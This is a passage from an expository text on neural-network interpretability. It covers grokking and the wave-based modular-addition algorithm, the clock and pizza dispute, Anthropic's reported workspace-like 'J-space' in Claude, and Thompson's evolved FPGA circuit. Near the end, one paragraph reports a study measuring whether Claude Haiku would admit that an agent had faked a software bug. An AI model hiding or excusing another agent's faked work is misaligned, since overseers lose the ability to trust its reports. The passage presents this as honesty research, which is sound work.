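Binz and colleagues know exactly which weights they added to Llama, but not how those weights improve its predictions. Researchers know much more about how a far smaller network works. It adds two numbers, starting again from zero at a fixed limit, as a clock does. Although it isn't a model of any brain, it is included here as an example of a nearly complete answer to the mechanism question, and because its behaviour was also puzzling at first. Long after the network had memorised its training examples, it began to answer new ones correctly.

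### Learning long after memorising

On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on modular addition and similar operations. They wrote out a table with the answer for every pair of inputs, trained a network on part of the table and tested it on the rest. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

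In their main example, the operation was division modulo 97 and the network was trained on half of the table. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps. It barely improved on the other examples until about step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Someone who stopped training at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network had only memorised the training examples. The team called this delayed success grokking.

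Power and colleagues reproduced the effect with many operations and several training methods, mostly when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise at all. For one operation, when the network saw 25% to 30% of the table, removing one more percentage point made it take 40% to 50% longer to generalise. With plenty of data, accuracy on training examples and new examples rose more or less together. The network never generalised on some operations, even when it saw 95% of the table. When the team plotted the trained weights, the numbers tended to form circles, but the team didn't work out how the networks calculated their answers.

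### Addition with waves

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, traced a sudden ability to its algorithm in a one-layer transformer. They trained it to add modulo 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It generalised after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

The network adds numbers by rotation. A smaller example is 3 + 6 modulo 7. If the numbers 0 to 6 are spaced evenly around a circle, about 51.4° apart, 3 is at 154.3° and 6 is at 308.6°. The two angles add up to 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°. That is the position of 2, which is the remainder when 9 is divided by 7.

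The network stores each angle as its cosine and sine, which rise and fall like waves as the input number increases. It adds two angles, x and y, with the identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 3 and 6, the cosines are −0.90 and 0.62 and the sines are 0.43 and −0.78. The identities give −0.22 and 0.97, the cosine and sine of 102.9°.

To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The score is 1 if the two angles coincide and lower otherwise. The network does this at several frequencies at once. At frequency 2, neighbouring numbers are two sevenths of a turn apart, and at frequency 3 they are three sevenths apart. The score of candidate c at frequency k is therefore cos(2πk(3 + 6 − c)/7), and the network adds up the scores:

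| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

All three waves peak at 2, and they cancel one another everywhere else.

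Frequency 1 alone would have been enough here, because the right answer's score of 1 is well above the best wrong answer's 0.62. With 113 candidates, though, the best wrong answer at any single frequency scores 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and no other would score more than about 2.6.

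### Evidence from weights, activity and ablations

The team found these waves by applying a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into its frequencies, to the network's weights. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong in the weights that encode the input numbers, and later parts of the network used five of these. The weights that produce the scores consisted almost entirely of cosines and sines at those five frequencies.

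The network's internal activity also matched the algorithm. In 433 of the 512 neurons in its middle layer, products of waves at a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activity. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When the team replaced those scores with this sum, predictions on new examples improved, with the loss falling from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

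Ablations showed that the network depends on the waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much higher, while removing all frequencies except these five reduced it by 70%. Removing the ten patterns of neural activity that carry the five cosines and five sines raised the loss to 5.27, above the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

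This answers the mechanism question more fully than anyone has for the other trained networks discussed so far. It also passes the test that Gao and Ganguli took from Feynman, because anyone who knows the five frequencies can estimate the scores on paper. It isn't quite complete, because the formula leaves 5% of the variation in the scores unexplained and 79 neurons don't fit the single-frequency description well.

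### What changed before the jump

Once the team knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before a sudden improvement. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the scores, and it measures how well the wave algorithm works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when only those frequencies are removed, and it measures how well the network can do without the algorithm.

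| Passes through the data | Loss on new examples | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400: memorisation | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400: circuit formation | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000: cleanup | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During the long middle phase, the network's performance hardly changed, but it relied more and more on waves to answer the training examples. The memorised material probably still spoiled its answers to new examples. The jump came when the network lost that material, after the algorithm had formed. The loss on new examples, which is a continuous measure, also dropped suddenly, so the jump can't be explained by all-or-nothing scoring, which can create apparent jumps in language models.

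*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports an even earlier trace of the algorithm in simpler networks without attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input. Some were trained with so many wrong labels that they got only 0.40% of answers right. The researchers measured where each neuron's wave peaked and built idealised networks from clean waves with the same peaks, which got 95.8% right. They conclude that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present. But the researchers supplied the clean waves themselves, so the result shows that the original networks contained the necessary information, though they couldn't yet use it to answer correctly.

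Researchers can calculate the progress measures only after training, because they need to know the final frequencies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, says this limitation is typical of such measures. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when a jump will happen.

### Why the general solution wins

The algorithm explains how the finished network adds, but not why training replaced a solution that already fitted every training example, or why doing so took so long.

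Many explanations start with weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Once a network has memorised its examples, reducing its errors further changes the weights very little, but weight decay keeps pushing towards any solution that needs smaller weights. In the modulo-113 network, the sum of the squared weights fell while the algorithm formed and fell faster during cleanup. Networks took much longer to grok with weaker weight decay, and they didn't grok at all without weight decay or another method of discouraging overfitting.

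Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, turned this into a testable theory. They call one circuit more efficient than another if it favours the right answer as strongly with smaller weights. A memorising circuit needs more weight for every example it stores, whereas a circuit that can add needs no more for 5,000 examples than for 500. Suppose, for illustration, that memorising uses one unit of weight per example and the addition circuit uses 2,000 units in total. The addition circuit then needs less weight than memorising once there are more than 2,000 examples.

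If there is such a critical size, two effects should follow. A network that has already grokked should lose the ability if researchers continue its training on a set well below the critical size, even if they only remove examples. Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of both circuits and generalise only partly. Varma and colleagues found both effects, which they named ungrokking and semi-grokking. In one case of semi-grokking, accuracy on new examples stopped at 83%. These results strongly support the theory because nobody had reported either effect before the team predicted it.

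Efficiency explains why the general circuit replaces the memorising one, but not why this happens late. The delay, according to the theory, also requires the general circuit to grow more slowly. In a simple simulation demonstrating the theory, the team set both growth speeds by hand, and the delay disappeared when the speeds were equal.

### Why it wins late

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer a reason for the delay. A network in the "lazy" regime barely changes its internal features, the patterns its neurons respond to, and fits the training data by combining the random features it started with. In the "rich" regime, it changes those features. The researchers argue that grokking happens when a network starts out lazy with features poorly suited to the task, and has enough data to generalise eventually but not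 immediately. The condition on data agrees with what Power's team saw when they varied the amount of data.

If this is right, making the network learn features from the beginning should remove the delay, and it does. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) lists several ways to do this, including starting with smaller weights, and describes grokking as a result of poor starting conditions. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) eliminated grokking on arithmetic-like tasks and produced it on tasks with images, language and molecules, where it doesn't normally appear. The delay is therefore not specific to modular addition.

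The role of weight decay is less certain. Power's team found that it helped more than any other setting they tried, but they switched it off for their main example to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. According to *To Grok Grokking* (2026), Andrey Gromov also found grokking on modular arithmetic without any such penalty. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which the delay can persist without weight decay.

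These findings are compatible with Varma's theory, which claims only that its conditions are sufficient for grokking, but the theory can't cover every case unless something else in the training acts like weight decay. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) offers one way to reconcile them. It proposes that weight decay triggers or speeds up the shift from lazy to rich learning, which tends to come later and less sharply without it. For one class of networks, *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) predicts that halving the strength of weight decay should double the length of the slow phase, while very strong weight decay should prevent the network from learning the features at all.

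Other evidence suggests that grokking has more than one cause. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and other methods with no neurons, so competition between neural circuits can't explain every case. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) cites a recent survey by Bertolotti and Cazzola, which found that the support for existing explanations varies with the task, the type of network and the training settings.

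*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines why a network settles on particular frequencies, using two-layer networks without attention. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies. During training, the frequency that started out strongest and best aligned with the neuron's output weights grows faster than the rest, until the neuron responds to it alone. The task and the training method lead neurons to use waves, but the frequency each neuron uses depends on its random starting weights. The main proofs cover neurons that square their input, but experiments with ReLU neurons showed the same pattern.

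### The clock and the pizza

Soon after Nanda's team published the algorithm, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that similar networks can add in a different way. The paper called the original algorithm the clock, because it adds angles, and the new one the pizza.

The pizza algorithm also starts by placing the numbers around a circle, but then it averages the two points. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 11 and 2, 10 and 3, and 6 and 7 all add up to 1. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie in the direction of half past twelve, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 lies in the opposite direction. All three midpoints are on one line through the centre, and each possible answer has its own line. The network finds which line the midpoint is closest to, like finding the right slice of a pizza.

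This method fails when the inputs are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10. A network can make up for this by using several circles with different frequencies, because numbers opposite each other on one circle may not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with one circle, it got 32.8% of its answers right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

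The weakness also makes the algorithm detectable. In a pizza network, but not in a clock network, the score of the right answer should depend on how far apart the inputs are. The team measured this on a scale from 0, where distance accounts for all the variation in that score, to 1, where it accounts for none. Their typical pizza network had a value of 0.17 and their typical clock network 0.85.

The main difference between these two networks was attention. The clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons. The team trained many networks with attention strengths ranging from fully off to fully on. Networks with weak attention mostly learned the pizza and those with strong attention mostly learned the clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger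 attention to learn the clock.

A less noticed result limits how widely both explanations apply. Of the one-layer networks that answered every test question correctly, only 34% arranged their numbers in clean circles. For networks with two to four layers, it was 6% to 12%. The team's standard for a circle was strict, so some of the remaining networks may have used nearly the same methods. But others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later study.

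### One algorithm or several

In 2025, two overlapping groups argued that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, the rule that let two modules of grid cells identify a position from two remainders. The theorem doesn't apply exactly to a prime number such as 113, which can't be split into smaller factors, so in this account networks use an approximate version. Each neuron responds to a group of candidate answers that are close together at its frequency, and only the right answer belongs to the groups at every frequency.

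The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. In networks that learn their own encoding of the input numbers, or have more than one hidden layer, this number should grow with the logarithm of the modulus, so squaring the modulus would only double the number of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues trained clocks, pizzas and simpler networks with many moduli and found that the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve.

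Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) concluded in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". They examined a network that Zhong's team had published as a clock and found that the input to its middle layer formed a filled disc, as in a pizza network. Across hundreds of trained networks, those with and without normal attention were almost indistinguishable by this measure. Networks that received the two numbers separately, instead of added together, formed a doughnut-shaped surface. The disc is a flattened version of this surface, so the researchers treat both shapes as one family.

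The two teams may disagree partly because they measured different stages of the calculation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at the signal before the ReLU step, where it is a sum of waves, one for each input. Nanda's team analysed the neurons' activity after that step, and passing a sum of waves through ReLU can create the products that the trigonometric identities require. Both descriptions could therefore be accurate for the stage they describe.

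Zhong's test doesn't settle which design a network uses. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained to add modulo 31 all scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on the distance scale, well inside the clock range. But the doughnut-forming networks also lack the dependence on distance, so a high score could mean either design. Comparing how much variation each formula explains can also mislead, according to the same study. The clock and pizza formulas each explained 81% of the variation in an artificial network of the other design.

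The teams agree on the broad mechanism for networks whose neurons respond to single waves. Such a network represents the numbers at a few frequencies and outputs the answer consistent with them. The teams still disagree about how the network combines its two inputs. A universal account would also have to cover Zhong's non-circular networks, which it can do only if their neurons turn out to follow simple waves too.

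### How far the method carries over

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) applied a similar analysis to another kind of small network, a diffusion model, which is the type used to generate images. The model learned to add numbers shown as pictures. It grokked, and Fourier analysis showed that it combined waves using the same trigonometric identities.

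Waves also appear in a full-sized language model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how a version of Llama with 8 billion weights answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model uses one set of neurons, built around ordinary base-10 addition, for months, weekdays and hours, rather than a separate 12-step circle for months and a seven-step circle for weekdays. These neurons respond in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 20. A neuron with a cycle of 10 responds to both 06:00 and 16:00, so it can't identify the hour on its own. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites this as a case where computations that are ambiguous separately give a clear answer together, as the frequencies do in the small network.

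The explanation is less complete than the one for the small network. All four cycles repeat every 20 steps, so if there are no others, something else in Llama must distinguish 2 from 22. For plain addition, the neurons' responses were also harder to separate into a part for each input. When the researchers replaced internal activity at this stage with activity from another prompt, the answer changed as their account predicted in only about 60% of cases.

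Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a great deal of manual work and that their progress measures apply only to small networks on one task. They also had an advantage most researchers lack, because mathematicians already understood modular addition and could recognise the identities in the weights. The task also has a short set of rules, as tic-tac-toe does. If Lillicrap and Kording are right that object recognition has no such short set of rules, researchers may find no comparably short algorithm in a network that recognises cats.

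## A workspace-like structure found in language models

Large language models have no counterpart to the mathematics that helped Nanda and colleagues, but a theory of the brain can suggest what to look for in them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude, the company's language model, contains something like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information conscious in people. Nobody designed this structure. The evidence that it affects Claude's answers is good, but the evidence that it resembles anything in a brain is weaker.

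### A store that many processes share

The cognitive scientist Bernard Baars introduced global workspace theory in 1988. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, such as recognising a face or keeping one's balance, and these mostly can't use one another's results. At any moment a small amount of information enters a shared store, the workspace, where all the processes can use it. Some of them produce speech, so people can report what is in the workspace.

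The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux turned this idea into a series of simulated neural networks, known as the Dehaene–Changeux model. The 1998 version has specialised processors and a separate set of workspace neurons with long-range connections. It was tested on the Stroop task, in which people see a word such as "red" in green ink and have to name the colour of the ink. The designers built the workspace into the model deliberately. If one appeared in a network that wasn't designed to have it, that would suggest that the arrangement is useful in itself.

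Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe two signs of a workspace in the brain. One is ignition, in which activity suddenly grows and spreads across the cortex about a quarter of a second after a person sees something strong enough to notice. A weaker stimulus causes local activity that soon dies away. The other sign is limited capacity, which is why people concentrating on one thing can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit.

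### Finding what a model is ready to say

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for every token it reads, and each layer updates the list in turn. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses the scores to choose the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call a pattern in these numbers verbalizable if the model is ready to put it into words when the occasion arises, even if it isn't about to do so.

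They find such patterns with a method they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer l, they calculate

Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

where h(l, t) is the list of numbers at layer l and position t, and h(final, t′) is the list at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in the first list alters the second. The team averaged it over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text. Combining Jₗ with the model's own conversion from numbers to scores gives one vector for each token, which is the pattern that tends to make the model say that token.

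Averaging matters because a pattern can raise a word's score in some passages and lower it in others. Suppose adding one pattern raises the score of "spider" by 2, 1 and 3 in three passages, while adding another raises it by 6 in one passage and lowers it by 3 in the other two. The averages are 2 and 0, so only the first pattern counts as a general readiness to output "spider".

Usually only a few of these vectors are strongly active at once. The team defines the J-space as all the patterns that a mixture of a few token vectors can make, typically no more than 25. The definition needs a limit because there are more tokens than numbers in the list, so a mixture of unlimited vectors could make any pattern. The team admits that its choice of limit is somewhat arbitrary. The J-space is not a separate compartment, and at every layer it accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's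 activity.

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team repeated the main ones on a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, and a larger one, Opus 4.5, and ran some further analyses on Opus 4.6. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space holds meaningful content from a little over a third of the way through the layers until just before the end. In the final layers, it only shows the next token.

The researchers tested five abilities that a model with a workspace should have. It should be able to report the workspace's contents, bring in a concept when told to, reason with the contents, use one concept for many purposes, and do routine work without using the workspace. They also looked for three structural features: a limited band of layers, limited capacity, and connections that spread the contents widely.

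### Replacing a spider with an ant

One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers the J-lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The team measured how strongly the model's activity pointed along the vectors for "spider" and "ant". Swapping only these two amounts changed the answer from 8 to 6.

In 50 questions of this kind, swapping the unspoken concept for a random one from the same category produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku. The model seems to use the animal to work out the number, because swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers directly. If the vector for "ant" just contained a little of the vector for "6", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

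The most useful control tests whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the model's activity. The team built a representation of each concept without the J-lens, by averaging the model's activity over prompts about that concept. They then divided this representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Sonnet had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it in one test, and answer questions like the one about the spider in the other.

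| What the team exchanged | Naming an item: new item among top five outputs | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Part outside the J-space | 5% | 28% |
| Part outside, with the concept's J-space activity held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space carried only 6–7% of the variation in the first test and roughly 10–15% in the second. Most of the activity that distinguishes one concept from another in Claude therefore has little effect on these answers unless it first changes the J-space.

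The team also tested whether the same vector works for different purposes. Replacing the "France" vector with the "China" vector changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, swapping vectors produced the correct new answer only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and badly for number words, which were only weakly present in the J-space.

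### The structure, and the worry about words

The J-lens has a vector for each token and no others, so it could only find words. The finding that Claude can report what is in the J-space is therefore partly built into the method, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. But the definition of the J-lens does not guarantee the result of the spider experiment. The team chose the vector for "ant" because it makes the model say "ant", but the model said "6".

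In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel calls the J-space an "unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness". He says that none of the paper's controls addresses his criticism, because it concerns the method everything else depends on. His objection has force against measuring consciousness this way, because a method that looks for what a system can put into words can't detect an experience the system can't report. But the claim that the J-space affects Claude's reasoning is falsifiable. The part of a concept outside the J-space could have worked just as well, but the results in the table show that it did not.

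The result is also limited because the J-lens would miss any workspace Claude may have for things without names. The controls in the table don't rule out such a workspace, because every task ended in a short verbal answer and most depended on a concept with a one-word name. The J-lens also shows only part of some ordinary words that take several tokens, so "photosynthesis" appears as "phot". A second method partly fixes this by covering about 12,700 common words, but it is still limited to words. A better test would be a task that is hard to do in words, such as imagining a shape after several rotations. If Claude could still do it while its J-space activity was held fixed, some of its flexible reasoning must take place outside the J-space.

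Some evidence for a boundary in the middle layers doesn't depend on the J-lens. In one experiment, Sonnet received artificial mixtures of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the model's overall activity varied smoothly with the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the layers, where the J-space begins to hold meaningful content, the activity jumped to the pattern for one country or the other.

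Anthropic has not released Claude's weights, so outsiders can't rerun these experiments on the same models. It did release its code, and Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. The code and example make the method easier to check, but they are far from an independent replication of the interventions.

### Whether it does the work of a workspace

The strongest evidence comes from cases where Claude has the same information in two tasks but needs the J-space for only one. Researchers showed Sonnet passages broken into lines of about equal width and asked it to continue them. Sonnet broke the new line in roughly the right place, which requires tracking the number of characters, yet no numbers appeared in the J-space. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties in the J-space did not change where the line broke. When the researchers asked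 how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, it changed the answer from F to S. The results were similar across 11 passages.

The team also removed the ten most active J-space vectors at every position, except those for words the model was likely to say next. The strongest version of this removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Sonnet judged the sentiment of a text and answered multiple-choice exam questions about as well as before, but it translated, summarised and completed analogies worse than an intact Haiku did. It did much better on school maths problems when it could write out the steps, presumably because the written steps replaced what the J-space would have held. Some of the decline in translation may be due to damage building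 up over long answers, but this does not explain the failure on two-step questions with short answers.

In *No Space Like J-Space*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the work but notes that the researchers define automatic processing as whatever doesn't need the J-space. That definition guarantees that automatic tasks survive without it. Gurnee and colleagues concede that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. Few people would have guessed that translation would suffer without it but answering exam questions would not. The experiment with line widths mostly avoids this problem because it compares different uses of the same information.

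The evidence for deliberate control is weaker than it first appears. When the team told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" appeared in the J-space, and it did not appear without any instruction. But in tests with concepts like this, mentioning the concept in the prompt worked almost as well as telling Claude to concentrate on it. Telling Claude that the concept was irrelevant did reduce its presence below the level produced by mentioning it, so there is some control.

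Dehaene and Naccache suggested a test that gives better evidence. The researchers gave Claude a text that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, then asked it to name either the country or a different one. Removing the implied concept from the early part of the workspace barely affected Claude's ability to name the country, but made Claude about five times as likely to name it when asked for a different one. One would expect this if Claude needs the workspace to override an automatic response.

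The model also appears to spread the contents of the J-space widely. In the middle layers, the next stage of processing amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random patterns. This is partly expected, since the J-lens picks out patterns that strongly affect the output, and later amplification is one reason a pattern might do so. Stronger evidence comes from disabling parts of the model. Its attention is divided among many units called heads, and the researchers identified the 1% that seemed best at relaying the J-space. In a test where they planted a concept in the model's activity and asked whether it noticed anything, disabling these heads reduced correct reports from 54% to 9%. Disabling the same number of random heads caused no such drop.

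### How closely it resembles the brain's

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark. They helped develop the theory it appears to support, so they are not neutral, but they are careful to note where the comparison fails.

The clearest difference is anatomical. Their theory predicts special workspace neurons with long connections, whereas Claude's J-space uses the same units as the rest of its processing. In the brain, loops of connections keep the workspace's contents active. In Claude, activity passes through the layers once per token, and the model can continue a long calculation only by writing text and reading it back. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a deep stack of layers may do the job of the brain's loops over short periods. They also say they have not shown that the rest of Claude consists of separate, specialised modules. This is a large gap because the workspace's purpose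 in the original theory is to connect such modules.

The J-space's capacity is closer to the three or four items usually given for human working memory than its twenty-five active vectors suggest, because many of those vectors describe the same thing. When Sonnet read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were in the J-space at any point, and just one or two in any single layer. With a list of animals, the J-space filled with animal words, including some that Sonnet hadn't yet read, so it was probably representing the category. But a small workspace limits Claude less than it limits a person, because Claude's attention mechanism can go back to any earlier word in the text.

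The jump from a mixture of two countries to one of them looks like ignition, and it was slightly sharper in the J-space than in the model's activity as a whole. But both countries were strong enough to notice, and the model only had to select one. In the brain, ignition also determines whether a faint stimulus enters the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache propose testing this by showing a model images of gradually increasing contrast. If the J-space works like the brain's workspace, the content should appear there suddenly while activity in earlier layers rises smoothly.

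### What the researchers say about consciousness

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "access consciousness", which means only that information is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. They take no position on how this relates to subjective experience. They do not claim that Claude has the full architecture of global workspace theory, and they say their results have no bearing on theories that tie consciousness to biology.

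In one experiment, the team removed part of the J-space from Sonnet and two Opus models. The models' descriptions of their own "stream of consciousness" became flatter and more mechanical, while control disturbances of the same size made little difference. Their descriptions of other people's experiences also became flatter. The J-space therefore seems to help Claude write about experience in general, so this result is not evidence that Claude has experiences.

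Dehaene and Naccache say more, because in their theory becoming conscious of something is nothing more than its entering the workspace. They think Claude has many of the ingredients, but they stress that it has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. They also expect some critics to conclude instead that finding a workspace in a machine without experience refutes the theory. Hugging Face is more cautious, saying that the work doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experience. If consciousness is strongly emergent, as Chalmers believes, no finding about Claude's calculations could settle the question on its own.

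### What is known about its mechanism and origin

Researchers can explain some of Claude's answers by identifying an intermediate concept and predicting what will happen if they replace it with another. This explanation is much less complete than the one Nanda's team gave for modular addition. The J-lens might show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model combines them. Nor does anyone know how the model selects concepts for the J-space. The line-width experiment shows that the question in the prompt affects the selection, but Gurnee and colleagues have not found the components responsible.

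They offer several reasons why training on text might produce such a structure. A shared format lets many parts of the network use an intermediate result computed by one part, which is useful for a model that has to handle all kinds of questions. The format may be verbal because a language model can act only by producing words, and later layers can turn a verbal format into output with little conversion. Or it may be verbal because most of the model's input is words. If the output is the reason, a language model that also generates images could develop a visual part of its workspace.

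No experiment has yet tested these explanations directly. The team found the J-space in a base model, which had learned only to predict text, before the training that makes Claude an assistant. Learning to predict text is therefore enough to produce the J-space, but the researchers don't know when it appears or whether small models have it.

In an experiment that comes closer, the researchers trained Haiku to write a reflection on honesty whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one, then tested it without interruptions. On a test of whether it would admit that an agent had faked a software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-space vectors for words to do with ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but had no effect on the original model. So training a model to say something can change how it reasons when it doesn't say it. This supports a link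 between speech and silent reasoning, but the experiment changed the contents of a J-space that Haiku already had. To study how the J-space originates, someone could train small models on texts that do or don't require several steps of inference, and look for the J-space at intervals during training.

These experiments did not compare Claude's activity with brain recordings, so whether the brain works the same way remains open. A good brain score would not be enough to show that it does, for the reasons that apply to Centaur. For a more specific comparison, Dehaene and Naccache suggest recording large numbers of neurons in the prefrontal cortex to find out whether conscious contents depend on dedicated cells or, as in Claude, on overlapping patterns in cells that also do other work.

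## How to tell a genuine mystery from an unexamined mechanism

Nobody knows how Claude selects the concepts that enter its J-space. The selection may be very hard to explain, or perhaps nobody has run the right experiment yet. Two studies of computer chips show how easily people confuse the two. In one, an engineer found parts that affected a circuit even though its wiring diagram showed no way for them to do so. In the other, two researchers applied the standard tools of neuroscience to a chip that engineers understand completely, and learned little about how it works.

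### A circuit that used more than its wiring

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Adrian Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that no person designed. It had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady low voltage for one and a steady high voltage for the other. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits. He made 100 cells available, and 1,800 bits specified a complete design.

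A program started with 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the real chip and scored it by how differently the chip responded to the two tones. It kept the best string and made 49 new ones by mixing and mutating strings, favoring those that had scored well. After about 4,100 rounds, Thompson could see no faults in the output. The circuit had no clock for timing the tones. Each cell responds within about 5 nanoseconds, whereas one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds.

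To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held their outputs at constant values and checked whether the circuit still worked. The circuit needed only 32 cells, and some of these had no connected path through which they could affect its output. Yet holding the output of one such cell constant severely impaired the circuit, even though no other cell used that output. Thompson suggested that neighbouring cells were influencing one another through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

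Later investigators explained most of what these cells do. The cells lie on or beside the paths of signals whose delays are critical, and changing those delays in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells. But the investigators could not explain how the circuit tells long pulses from short ones. The whole circuit falls still while the input is high, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low, it responds according to whether the pulse lasted 50,000 or 500,000 nanoseconds. The investigators ruled out hidden activity and heating. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. Their best guess was that charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere on the chip, but they couldn't confirm it.

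So part of the cause was missing from the wiring diagram, the natural place to start. The diagram represents a cell as a switch that affects only the cells connected to it, so nobody could have found the answer by studying it more closely. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment on a modern chip, which also produced a working tone discriminator. This reproduces Thompson's achievement, but we can't learn from a new circuit on different hardware how the old one measured time.

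The published description of a brain model can leave out the cause of its results, even when the model runs as software and stray electric charge is not a possible cause. The papers on grid cells described a training target that differed from the one in the code, so readers who relied on the papers would have looked in the wrong place for the cause of the hexagonal firing patterns.

### A familiar chip that standard methods could not explain

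*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) analysed the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, as if it were a brain. The paper treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. The chip has 3,510 transistors of the kind studied, and a complete wiring map lets a simulator reproduce its activity exactly.

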